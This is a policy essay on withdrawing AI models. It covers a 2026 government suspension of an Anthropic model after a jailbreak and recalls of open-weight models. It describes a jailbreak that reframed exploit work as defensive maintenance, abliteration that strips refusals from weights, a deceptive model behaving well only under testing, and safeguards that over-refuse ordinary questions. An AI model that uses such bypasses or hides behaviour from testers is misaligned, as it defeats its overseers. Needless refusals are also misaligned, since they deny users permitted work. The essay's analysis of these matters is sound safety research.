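The most basic question was whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Fable 5's users never received its weights. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown points out that these were still on the BIS website. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS the power to control remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power.

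Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible reply that access might leak the technology itself. A rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has complained about Chinese laboratories doing this. The essay answers that a skilled person can also work backwards from the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs to something like its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The comparison is good, though distillation seems to be a more practical route to a rival product than reverse engineering usually is.

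On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the letter had not required one (S&P Global (2026)).

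On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. A week later Commerce withdrew the controls, so the court may never decide whether they were lawful. That leaves BIS free to try the same method again. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June executive order.

### The government's case

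Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, so officials made their case afterwards, mostly through the press and often without giving their names.

David Sacks, the former White House AI "czar", gave the fullest public account. He wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration acted reluctantly (Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

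People close to Anthropic dispute part of this. One told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the first call included no details, only a demand to take Fable 5 down, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be mostly right if Anthropic refused to withdraw the model and didn't yet know what it was supposed to fix. But Amodei argued in later calls that day that the bypass was narrow, so by then he knew something about it.

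The government's case depends mainly on how much access the jailbreak gave. Fox Business reported that it unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5, the more advanced model. If that were true, anyone with a subscription and the right prompts could have used those abilities to attack banks or hospitals, and a fast shutdown would be easy to defend. The government has not published evidence for the claim.

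An official told Axios that the government singled out Anthropic because no other company's models had reached the level set by Mythos, so they were not a national security threat. Any future model that reached that level would have to go through the administration first, the official said. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion.

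Amazon's involvement makes the warning more credible because the company is a major investor in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud, so it stood to lose money if the models went offline. According to several news reports, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House himself. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it doesn't discuss the details. In July, Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

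There is a reasonable argument for acting before the facts were clear, because a shutdown can be reversed in two weeks, unlike a successful attack on a power company. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the model could pose risks large enough to prompt government action if they came from another technology. Officials also had some reason to doubt the safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 described a jailbreak that the UK's AI Security Institute had built within hours and extended to longer agent tasks within days.

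That argument supports a pause better than it supports using export control to impose one. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it cut off allied governments when they were supposed to be using the model for cyber defense.

Some critics suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed use for "all lawful purposes", and Senator Mark Warner asked whether objective security concerns were driving the order. The suspicion is understandable, but Amazon's warning was real, and OpenAI also went through a government-required preview before it widely released its GPT-5.6 models in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

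### Anthropic's case

Anthropic accepted that the researchers had gotten past a safeguard. It disputed that anything dangerous lay behind it.

Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers and still reach only material that Anthropic would have been willing to allow. Anthropic says this is what happened. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

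Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the single exploit could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. All of these models had stayed online during the suspension.

If the comparison is sound, it defeats most of the government's case, because withdrawing one model achieves little when eight others can do the same thing. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal at stake. It knew which flaws to look for, and it didn't say how many attempts each model needed. A model that finds a flaw once in fifty tries is much less useful to an attacker than one that finds it every time. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers had asked Fable 5 to do. Anthropic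 says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but outsiders can't confirm that from the list of eight models.

The company also objected to the procedure. It had only verbal evidence when the order came, and it argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress had not created such a process, although lawmakers have since proposed several.

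### What the outside experts said

Anthropic sent the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had asked Fable 5 to review code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. It refused at first, but cooperated when they presented the work as ordinary defensive maintenance. They then turned its output into scripts that test whether a repair works, which took several manual steps.

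Moussouris concluded that the report showed defenders' daily work and no real bypass. Anthropic describes the scripts as demonstrating an exploit, while Moussouris describes them as testing a repair. Both descriptions may fit the same code, because testing a security repair often requires attempting the attack it is meant to stop. This makes security software hard to classify as defensive or offensive.

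Nearly 80 other security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that they used several other models for the same work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The letter is good evidence about what rival models can do, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, which makes it weak evidence about what Amazon found.

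The government has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, but the public knows CAISI's view mainly secondhand. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". When asked in July whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was CAISI's job. Oddly, each side could point to the same testers. Commerce may have thought that very strong safeguards were still not strong enough for this model, but outsiders can't check without a published CAISI assessment.

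### The new classifier

To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a new classifier, with the government's involvement, to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases produce nothing detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

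The 99% figure applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop others. Anthropic also admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

False alarms of this kind add up quickly because attackers are rare. In an invented example, 10 million coding requests include 100 attempts at misuse, and a classifier catches 99% of the attempts but also flags 1% of the harmless requests. It stops 99 attempts and interrupts about 100,000 harmless jobs, roughly a thousand for each attempt stopped. Halving the false alarm rate would spare about 50,000 of those jobs, but the classifier would still interrupt about 500 for each attempt stopped.

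Fable 5's safeguards were already blocking a lot of harmless work before the change. The testing company Vals AI ran it on a set of graduate-level science questions and let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. The pair scored 93.18%, but the score fell to 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5 had therefore refused more than a third of the questions. The test covered science and the new classifier affects coding, but the result shows how many refusals a fallback can hide from a user who looks only at the final answers.

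In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that the repair had hindered defenders, as she had predicted, because debugging is a large part of their work. She worried most about organizations that would never qualify for Mythos 5 and now had a weaker tool. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier to reduce false alarms.

### Scoring a jailbreak

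The dispute lasted more than two weeks partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. When it announced Fable 5's return, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it had begun drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Applied to Amazon's finding, they come out roughly like this:

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None on Anthropic's evidence, high on the government's claim |
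| Breadth | How many different targets or attack types it works on | Several flaws, with no public evidence that it worked for other kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Fairly low, since the researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | High, since Amazon found it within days and Anthropic then outlined it publicly |

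Anthropic published a fuller draft soon after Fable 5 returned. It uses the sum of the four scores to place a jailbreak on a five-step Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. Assessors may raise the grade set by the total, for instance when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

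A score of zero for capability gain makes a finding CJS-0, whatever its other scores would have been. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding is a CJS-0, and the most disruptive withdrawal of an AI model so far was a response to something the scale doesn't count as a risk. If officials were right that the workaround opened Mythos's full abilities, the finding would score near the top. The criteria alone couldn't have settled this in June, but they would have identified the experiment that mattered, which was to try the same tasks on other models.

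When a jailbreak is scored by how much it adds to existing tools, its score falls as those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. That is sensible for one old flaw. For whole models, it has the same weakness as marginal risk, since two companies with equally dangerous models could each grade its own jailbreak as harmless by counting the other's model as an existing tool.

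Who grades the jailbreaks also matters. Four days before Anthropic announced its criteria, CNAS wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and grade it themselves. CNAS's four measures overlap with Anthropic's, but Anthropic's list doesn't include depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or an extended task that the model carries out as an agent. Depth seems worth adding, since an attacker gains much more from a model that keeps working for hours.

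The proposal has progressed slowly since. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that security professionals recognized what the proposal was based on, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that companies use to rank ordinary software flaws. Anthropic opened a program for researchers to report Fable 5 jailbreaks and said it was setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock, but in late November 2026 it still described the scale as an early draft. It has promised to begin countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the worst kind, though these may not include taking the model offline.

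### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models remained available, so most people could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening. Companies that had connected their software directly to Fable 5 had more to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that might call either model, including tools that move to the newest model automatically, and to check whether a replacement met their own rules and contracts. A bank that must validate each model before using it can't complete that check overnight.

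The shutdown also affected people outside the United States whom the US government had no dispute with. The British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had been piloting Fable 5 and companies had been testing it. Foreign organizations also waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5, because the June 26 partial approval covered a set of US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On June 30, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

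The order also damaged confidence in American suppliers. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". One analyst told Axios (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026) that export controls always encourage people to develop alternative suppliers, and Axios thought Chinese models might benefit. It's too early to say how many customers have switched suppliers. Bracy quotes a lawyer, Brian Hengesbaugh, who advised companies to plan for losing access to AI models as they would for any other business interruption.

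When Fable 5 came back, some subscribers complained that it refused basic biology questions and more coding tasks than before. Others objected that Anthropic would soon charge extra for it, and the company moved the end of subscribers' included access from July 7 to July 12.

### Did the suspension reduce risk?

The order kept everyone, including any attackers, off Fable 5 for nineteen days. Whether that prevented any harm depends on what those attackers would have done with it, and they had plenty of substitutes, as they do when an old model is retired. Anyone who wanted the help described in Amazon's report could have gotten it that weekend from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, and no US agency could have stopped them from using Kimi. Moussouris thought Chinese developers were inconvenienced but kept working with GPT-5.5 and other models.

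The suspension would have been more useful if the jailbreak unlocked abilities that only Mythos had, or if a second, worse jailbreak was about to appear. No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 had surfaced by June 30, despite continued testing by experts. This is mild evidence that a worse one was not imminent, though most potential attackers had no access to the model during that testing.

Turning off Mythos 5 probably made things worse. Amazon had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but Mythos 5 never had most of those safeguards and relied instead on Anthropic choosing who could use it. Those users were defenders looking for flaws in important software, and they had to use weaker tools for two weeks or more. The government seems to have accepted this reasoning in part, since it allowed Mythos 5 back first, for organizations it had approved.

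The lasting safety gains came from the commitments Anthropic made to get the controls lifted. The new classifier blocks one technique. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for the government's own tests. In tests published later that summer, FAR.AI found Fable 5 much harder to jailbreak than some rival models, but without the same tests on the June version, there is no way to tell whether the new classifier helped.

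Officials would say that Anthropic agreed to all this only because they had shut down its models. That may be true of the classifier, since the company had argued firmly that the finding was harmless. It is less convincing for the testing, because Anthropic had worked with government evaluators for nearly two years before the order.

The order may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. Companies now know that reporting a weakness in their own model or a partner's to the US government can get the model taken offline worldwide the same day. Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government as a result. Officials would then learn about the next serious jailbreak later than they learned about this one.

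## Withdrawing a model whose weights have been released

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for the whole world in one evening because it and its cloud partners ran every copy. The developer of Kimi K2.7, the Chinese open-weight model that found the same software flaws in Anthropic's comparison, had no such option, because other people already had the files. A developer that regrets releasing a model's weights can still do several things, but none of them reaches every copy:

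| Step | What it achieves | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the official download page | Ends downloads from the best-known address and breaks programs that fetch the model from there | Saved copies, re-uploads and every model built from the original |
| Change the licence | Sets new terms for future downloads | Copies that people got under the old terms |
| Ask hosting sites to remove copies | Makes the model harder to find | Sites that refuse, altered copies and private machines |
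| Close the developer's own hosted version | Cuts off people who used that service | Downloads and other companies' servers |
| Publish a safer successor | Gives users a reason to switch | Anyone who prefers the old model |

Changing the licence is probably the least effective measure. Many developers release weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable right to copy and share them. The developer can put stricter terms on its next version, but people who have the old one keep their rights to it. Stronger wording doesn't help much either. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, reserves a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but the weights file contains nothing that would let anyone do so.

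Hosting sites also have trouble recognizing copies, because people alter them. Users compress a model to fit on a smaller machine by storing each weight with fewer digits. They fine-tune it, or train it further on their own examples, and they merge it with other models, often by averaging the weights. A site can find an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, but any of these changes produces a different hash. The site then has to rely on the names and descriptions that uploaders choose.

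### WizardLM-2: a skipped test

On April 15, 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and within hours Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face. The team apologized the next day in a post quoted by Android Authority, explaining that it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new release process, and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) says that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication. So Microsoft withdrew the model because its staff had skipped a check, before anyone had shown that the model was harmful.

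Several people downloaded the model in the few hours it was available and put it back on the same two sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. In late July 2026, more than two years later, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* page, a re-upload of the largest version, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Someone else had posted compressed versions that use between two and eight bits per weight.

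The smallest version has about 7 billion weights and normally takes up about 14.5 gigabytes. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, offers a compressed copy of 4.1 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The number beside it, 615.4K, is presumably a count of downloads.

People could use the largest version without running it on their own computers. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to companies hosting models. According to its *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) page, no provider has served the model since November 18, 2026. Other companies were therefore still running it two and a half years after Microsoft withdrew it.

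One of the first was OctoAI, which had put the model on its servers almost immediately under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". It kept the model up after the withdrawal and had a testing firm, Vijil, run the kind of test Microsoft had missed. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, Vijil sent provocative prompts and scored the answers with an automated detector. WizardLM-2 had an average pass rate of 98.33% across nine categories, compared with 89.46% for Mixtral 8x22B, the Mistral model that Microsoft had fine-tuned to make it.

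OctoAI also reported 92.93% for an older rival, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, but that figure looks like a mistake, because the nine category scores in the same table average 98.49%. WizardLM-2 probably did about as well as Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and better than the model it came from. Its weakest result was on deliberate attacks, where it failed two of fifty prompts and the other models failed none. OctoAI was selling access to the model, so it had an interest in a good score. Even so, Microsoft seems to have withdrawn a fairly ordinary model. That makes the failed recall less worrying, though a dangerous model would have spread just as fast.

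Microsoft had announced a third size, with 70 billion weights, which Ollama's page lists as "coming soon". If the team had not yet uploaded that version, canceling its release would have kept it from the public. However, OctoAI noted that the deletion led to a surge of interest on Reddit from users who assumed that the model must be toxic.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5: a model trained on tainted data

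Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for about two years when its publisher removed it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION's large index of online images, used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators, contained links to sexually explicit images of children. LAION took the index down and worked with Stanford and child protection groups to clean it. On August 30, 2024, it announced that it had deleted more than 2,000 links.

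Cleaning LAION's index could not change models that developers had already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images. Stanford had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit imagery. Runway, a New York company, removed this version from Hugging Face the day before LAION's announcement, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

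Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained" and did not mention child safety. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still public. Runway may have been planning to remove all its models, since its Hugging Face page later listed none, but Harris's question could still have determined the timing.

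By September 7, nine days after the removal, Hugging Face had a community page called "SD v1.5" offering the same model. In November 2025 that page showed a download figure of 2.36 million for the model and 476,000 for a companion model that fills in missing parts of a picture. Comfy-Org also keeps an archive, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, and describes its copy as "hash-identical" to Runway's file, meaning the two match bit for bit. Comfy-Org says it preserves the model for accessibility and technical uses such as testing.

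Download figures overstate the number of people downloading the model, because an automated program may fetch the same file every time it runs. But they show that the model was still easy to get and heavily used after Runway removed it.

Removing the official page stopped programs that loaded the model from Runway's address from working on machines without a saved copy. The developer Nair explained in a post that users could fix this by pointing their program to a different address. A withdrawal that users can undo by editing one line of code won't stop someone who wants to make abuse images.

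Hugging Face could have removed the new copies, but a hosting site needs a reason to act on a request. Years earlier, Stability AI, another company behind Stable Diffusion, had asked Hugging Face to take down Runway's page, claiming that the release was a leak of its intellectual property. According to the discussion on Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* page, the site flagged the model as disputed, said it was awaiting a formal legal request, and invited both companies to reply in public. Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request. Runway would have had a weaker case in 2024, because it had released the model under a licence that allows sharing.

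### Gemma: closing one door

Google kept its open-weight Gemma models available and closed only one way of using them. On October 31, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her and links to fake news articles supporting it. *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her* (Nusca, 2025) reports Google's response that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and never meant it for factual questions.

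Google removed Gemma that weekend from AI Studio, its website where developers try out models. Users had to declare that they were developers, but Google had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there, according to Dataconomy's *Google pulls Gemma AI after senator says it fabricated a rape story* (2025). Developers could still use Gemma through Google's API, as Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) noted. So Google was still running the model on its own servers and could have stopped at any time.

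Three weeks later, Blackburn wrote to Google again. *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), a press release from her office, quotes her correct objection that the change to AI Studio did not affect the hundreds of applications into which developers had already put the same weights. She also pointed out that Gemini, Google's main model, did not make up the allegation when asked the same question, so Google evidently knew how to prevent it.

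Her demand that Google shut its models down completely until it could control them was less realistic, because Google cannot shut down the copies of Gemma on other people's machines. Removing Gemma from AI Studio also helped more than she acknowledged. False accusations do harm when people read and believe them, and a free website reaches more casual readers than a file that takes technical skill to run. The applications built on Gemma are the bigger gap in the withdrawal, since they may pass its false claims on to people who have never heard of the model.

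Blackburn wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, but that figure is almost certainly the number of downloads, not people. In April 2026, Google's *Gemma 4* announcement reported more than 400 million downloads and over 100,000 variants made by users. If both figures are roughly right, about half of those downloads came after the AI Studio incident.

If Google wanted to find and assess all of those variants, and each took a reviewer five minutes, the job would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and new variants would keep appearing.

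Gemma returned to AI Studio with Gemma 4, whose two largest models were available there at launch (The Next Web, 2026). Google had released earlier Gemma models under its own terms, which banned a list of harmful uses, but it released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such list. The change makes the models more attractive to businesses, but it also removes one of the few legal grounds on which Google could have objected to how someone used a copy.

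### Removals in 2026

In 2026, users again shared copies of a model that Microsoft had withdrawn. Microsoft released the weights of Mage-Flow, a model that generates and edits images, on July 22, according to the project's code page (Microsoft, 2026). It later removed the official download pages. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a brief report from a minor site, describes users sharing other copies and advising each other to save the code as well.

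One person who re-uploaded Microsoft's Mage-Flow to Hugging Face explains on the *Mage-Flow* page that they had archived the weights and were sharing them unchanged, as the model's MIT licence permits. Microsoft doesn't appear to have given a reason for the removal, so this may not be a safety case. It still shows that some people now expect official pages to disappear and save copies in advance.

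Hosting sites have also acted against models that other people altered. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks. In July, however, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", meaning that someone has removed the safeguards. To abliterate a model, a user finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusals and edits the weights to suppress it, which takes much less computing power than training a model.

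Many of these models are probably weak or made for harmless purposes, such as writing violent fiction. But a site that removes one and leaves thousands barely changes what an attacker can get. Stokel-Walker questions whether Hugging Face is following its own content policy.

When a site enforces a ban, users may move the models elsewhere. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to reproduce real people's likenesses after pressure from payment processors. Users had saved more than 5,000 of them and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A ban on one large site works much better if other large sites adopt it too.

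### Building limits into the weights

If developers can't recall weights, they might release weights that are hard to misuse. The most studied idea is to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. During training, the developer repeatedly copies the model, attacks the copy by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, and measures how well the attack worked. It then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. In simplified form, training tries to maximize

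usefulness of the model − *λ* × harmful ability after a simulated attack

where *λ* sets how much ordinary usefulness the developer will give up for resistance. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues tried this in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They trained a small language model to classify people's professions from text while making it hard for anyone to retrain it to identify their gender. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues applied a similar method to much larger models and reported that the safeguards survived long fine-tuning attacks.

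Those results did not hold up well. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined that method and a similar one, and found that small changes to the attack, such as reordering the training examples, could defeat the protection. The weakness is inherent to the method because the developer can simulate only some attacks. An attacker with a copy of the model can try others indefinitely, and the developer can't repair that copy.

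Leaving dangerous knowledge out in the first place has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. A search tool could supply it, so filtering protects best against people who don't know what to look for. It is also hard to see how a developer could filter out hacking skills without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

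Another proposal is to issue weights with a licence key or an expiry date. Weights are only numbers, so the software that runs them would have to check the key or date, and anyone can edit most of that software. A stricter version would encrypt the weights so that they run only inside a secure part of a chip, which would need a key from the developer each time. The developer could then withdraw the model by refusing to supply the key.

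Such a lock would restore much of the control a developer has over a hosted model, but users would lose much of what they wanted from open weights. They could no longer count on keeping the model, and they might not be able to inspect or retrain it. A single person who extracted the decrypted weights could also share them with everyone. None of the models in the three main cases had a lock of this kind.

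All of these remedies have to be in place before release, so they would not have helped Runway in 2024. Thousands of models on Hugging Face in 2026 had been stripped of their safeguards, which suggests that few developers have made safeguards that last.

### What openness offers in return

Open weights let people outside the company find faults and, sometimes, fix them. After Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, Vijil could test it for toxicity only because copies remained. Researchers need Stable Diffusion 1.5 to study how it came to produce abuse images, or how to detect them. A complete recall would have stopped this work along with the misuse.

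Defenders can also benefit from a model that nobody can withdraw. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company first tried to analyze the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to analyze and contain the intrusion, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Nvidia, which has since bought Hugging Face, leads an alliance of technology companies that treats open-weight models as essential to security. Its members have a commercial interest in this view, but closed models did fail a defender during an emergency in this case.

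Downloading a model can solve some of the problems that lead to a withdrawal. South Korea temporarily removed the DeepSeek chatbot from its app stores over allegations that it had sent users' data to China. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers can keep its data there.

Removing an open-weight model still does some good. Students and casual users usually follow the first link they find, and some give up at an error page. Removal also ends the developer's apparent endorsement and stops new projects from adopting the model by default. Demand falls over time as well, and other companies eventually stop hosting old models, though for commercial reasons and on their own schedule. For example, DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page says the company replaced the model because of low usage and now redirects requests to a newer one.

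The marginal risk of an ordinary open-weight model may also be small. WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of a model that remained freely available, so copies of it gave capable users little they couldn't have made themselves. This argument is weaker for Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though Comfy-Org calls it several generations out of date. Developers trained some later image models on more heavily filtered pictures, which made the old one more useful to people who wanted explicit images. An obsolete model can therefore remain the best tool for a particular harm if developers deliberately leave that ability out of its successors.

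### How the gap limits withdrawals of hosted models

Open-weight models also limit what a developer achieves by withdrawing a hosted one, as the estimate for Opus 4.6 showed. In general, if open models reach a hosted model's abilities *g* months after its release, and the developer withdraws it at the age of *a* months, the withdrawal keeps those abilities from misusers for about

*g* − *a* months, or no time at all if *a* is larger than *g*

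The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail by four to seven months in cyber abilities. If that is right, permanently banning Fable 5 three days after its release in June 2026 would have kept its cyber abilities scarce until between October 2026 and January 2027.

The formula doesn't apply to every harm. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, the model was 21 months old and open models had caught up with its general abilities. The lawsuits concerned its behaviour towards lonely or distressed users of a popular product, few of whom would have set up an open-weight replacement. A withdrawal can therefore protect people who did not seek out the harm, even long after it has stopped hindering anyone determined to find it.

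If Mythos 5 was far ahead of its rivals at hacking, open models might take longer than the average seven months to catch up in that ability. But attackers don't need expensive hardware to use an open model, because they can rent access from companies like the ones that hosted WizardLM-2. Those companies can refuse customers, but nobody can make all of them do so at once.

The gap has been shrinking. Researchers say China's embrace of open weights is closing the distance between Chinese and American AI, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models", with no guardrails. His company sells protection against attackers who use them, but the Institute's figures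 are consistent with his claim that the models are catching up.

Withdrawing a hosted model might slightly widen the gap between hosted and open-weight models, because open-weight developers could no longer collect its answers to train on, though they would keep any they already had.

The months of delay from a withdrawal can be valuable if defenders use them. Organizations that maintain banking or hospital software could search it with the strongest closed models and repair the flaws before attackers get an open-weight equivalent. To do this, defenders must keep their access while the public loses it. The June 2026 order at first did the reverse with Mythos 5.

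## The "deployment corrections" proposal for graded responses

In the cases so far, companies and governments mostly decided what to withdraw after problems had started. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers make much of that decision in advance, and their paper is still the main research on the question. They borrowed from cybersecurity, where companies assume that attackers will sometimes get in and keep a written plan for when they do.

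The proposal is based on the premise that testing before release can't catch every danger, partly because people find new tools and uses for a model. A deceptive model might also recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Developers also keep updating released models in small steps, and an update that skips testing can introduce a new danger.

The paper lists twenty corrections in five groups:

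| Group | What the developer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or serve only an approved list | Close the account of someone who is designing a pathogen |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users or applications | Cut the hourly prompt limit so that autonomous agents stall |
| Limits on abilities | Shorten the text the model can take in, reset long sessions, filter outputs, stop customers from retraining it, train out an ability, restrict how far it acts alone or how many users one running copy deals with | Block outputs that resemble viral genome sequences |
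| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer a narrower version, cut the model off from tools | Forbid its use in self-driving cars |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut power to its servers, destroy it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve | Remove a model and its predecessor together |

A developer can combine these measures, for instance by letting outside auditors retrain a model while denying that ability to everyone else. The range of options is meant to make it easier to act early. A company whose only option is a full shutdown will wait until it is sure there is a problem, because shutting down over a false alarm would hurt it much more than lowering a prompt limit for a weekend.

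The milder corrections require a developer to know who its users are. A developer can identify its own paying customers fairly easily, but not the people who use a customer's app. This was a problem for the June 2026 order, in which the government asked for what the paper would call a limit on users, and the result was a shutdown.

### The four stages

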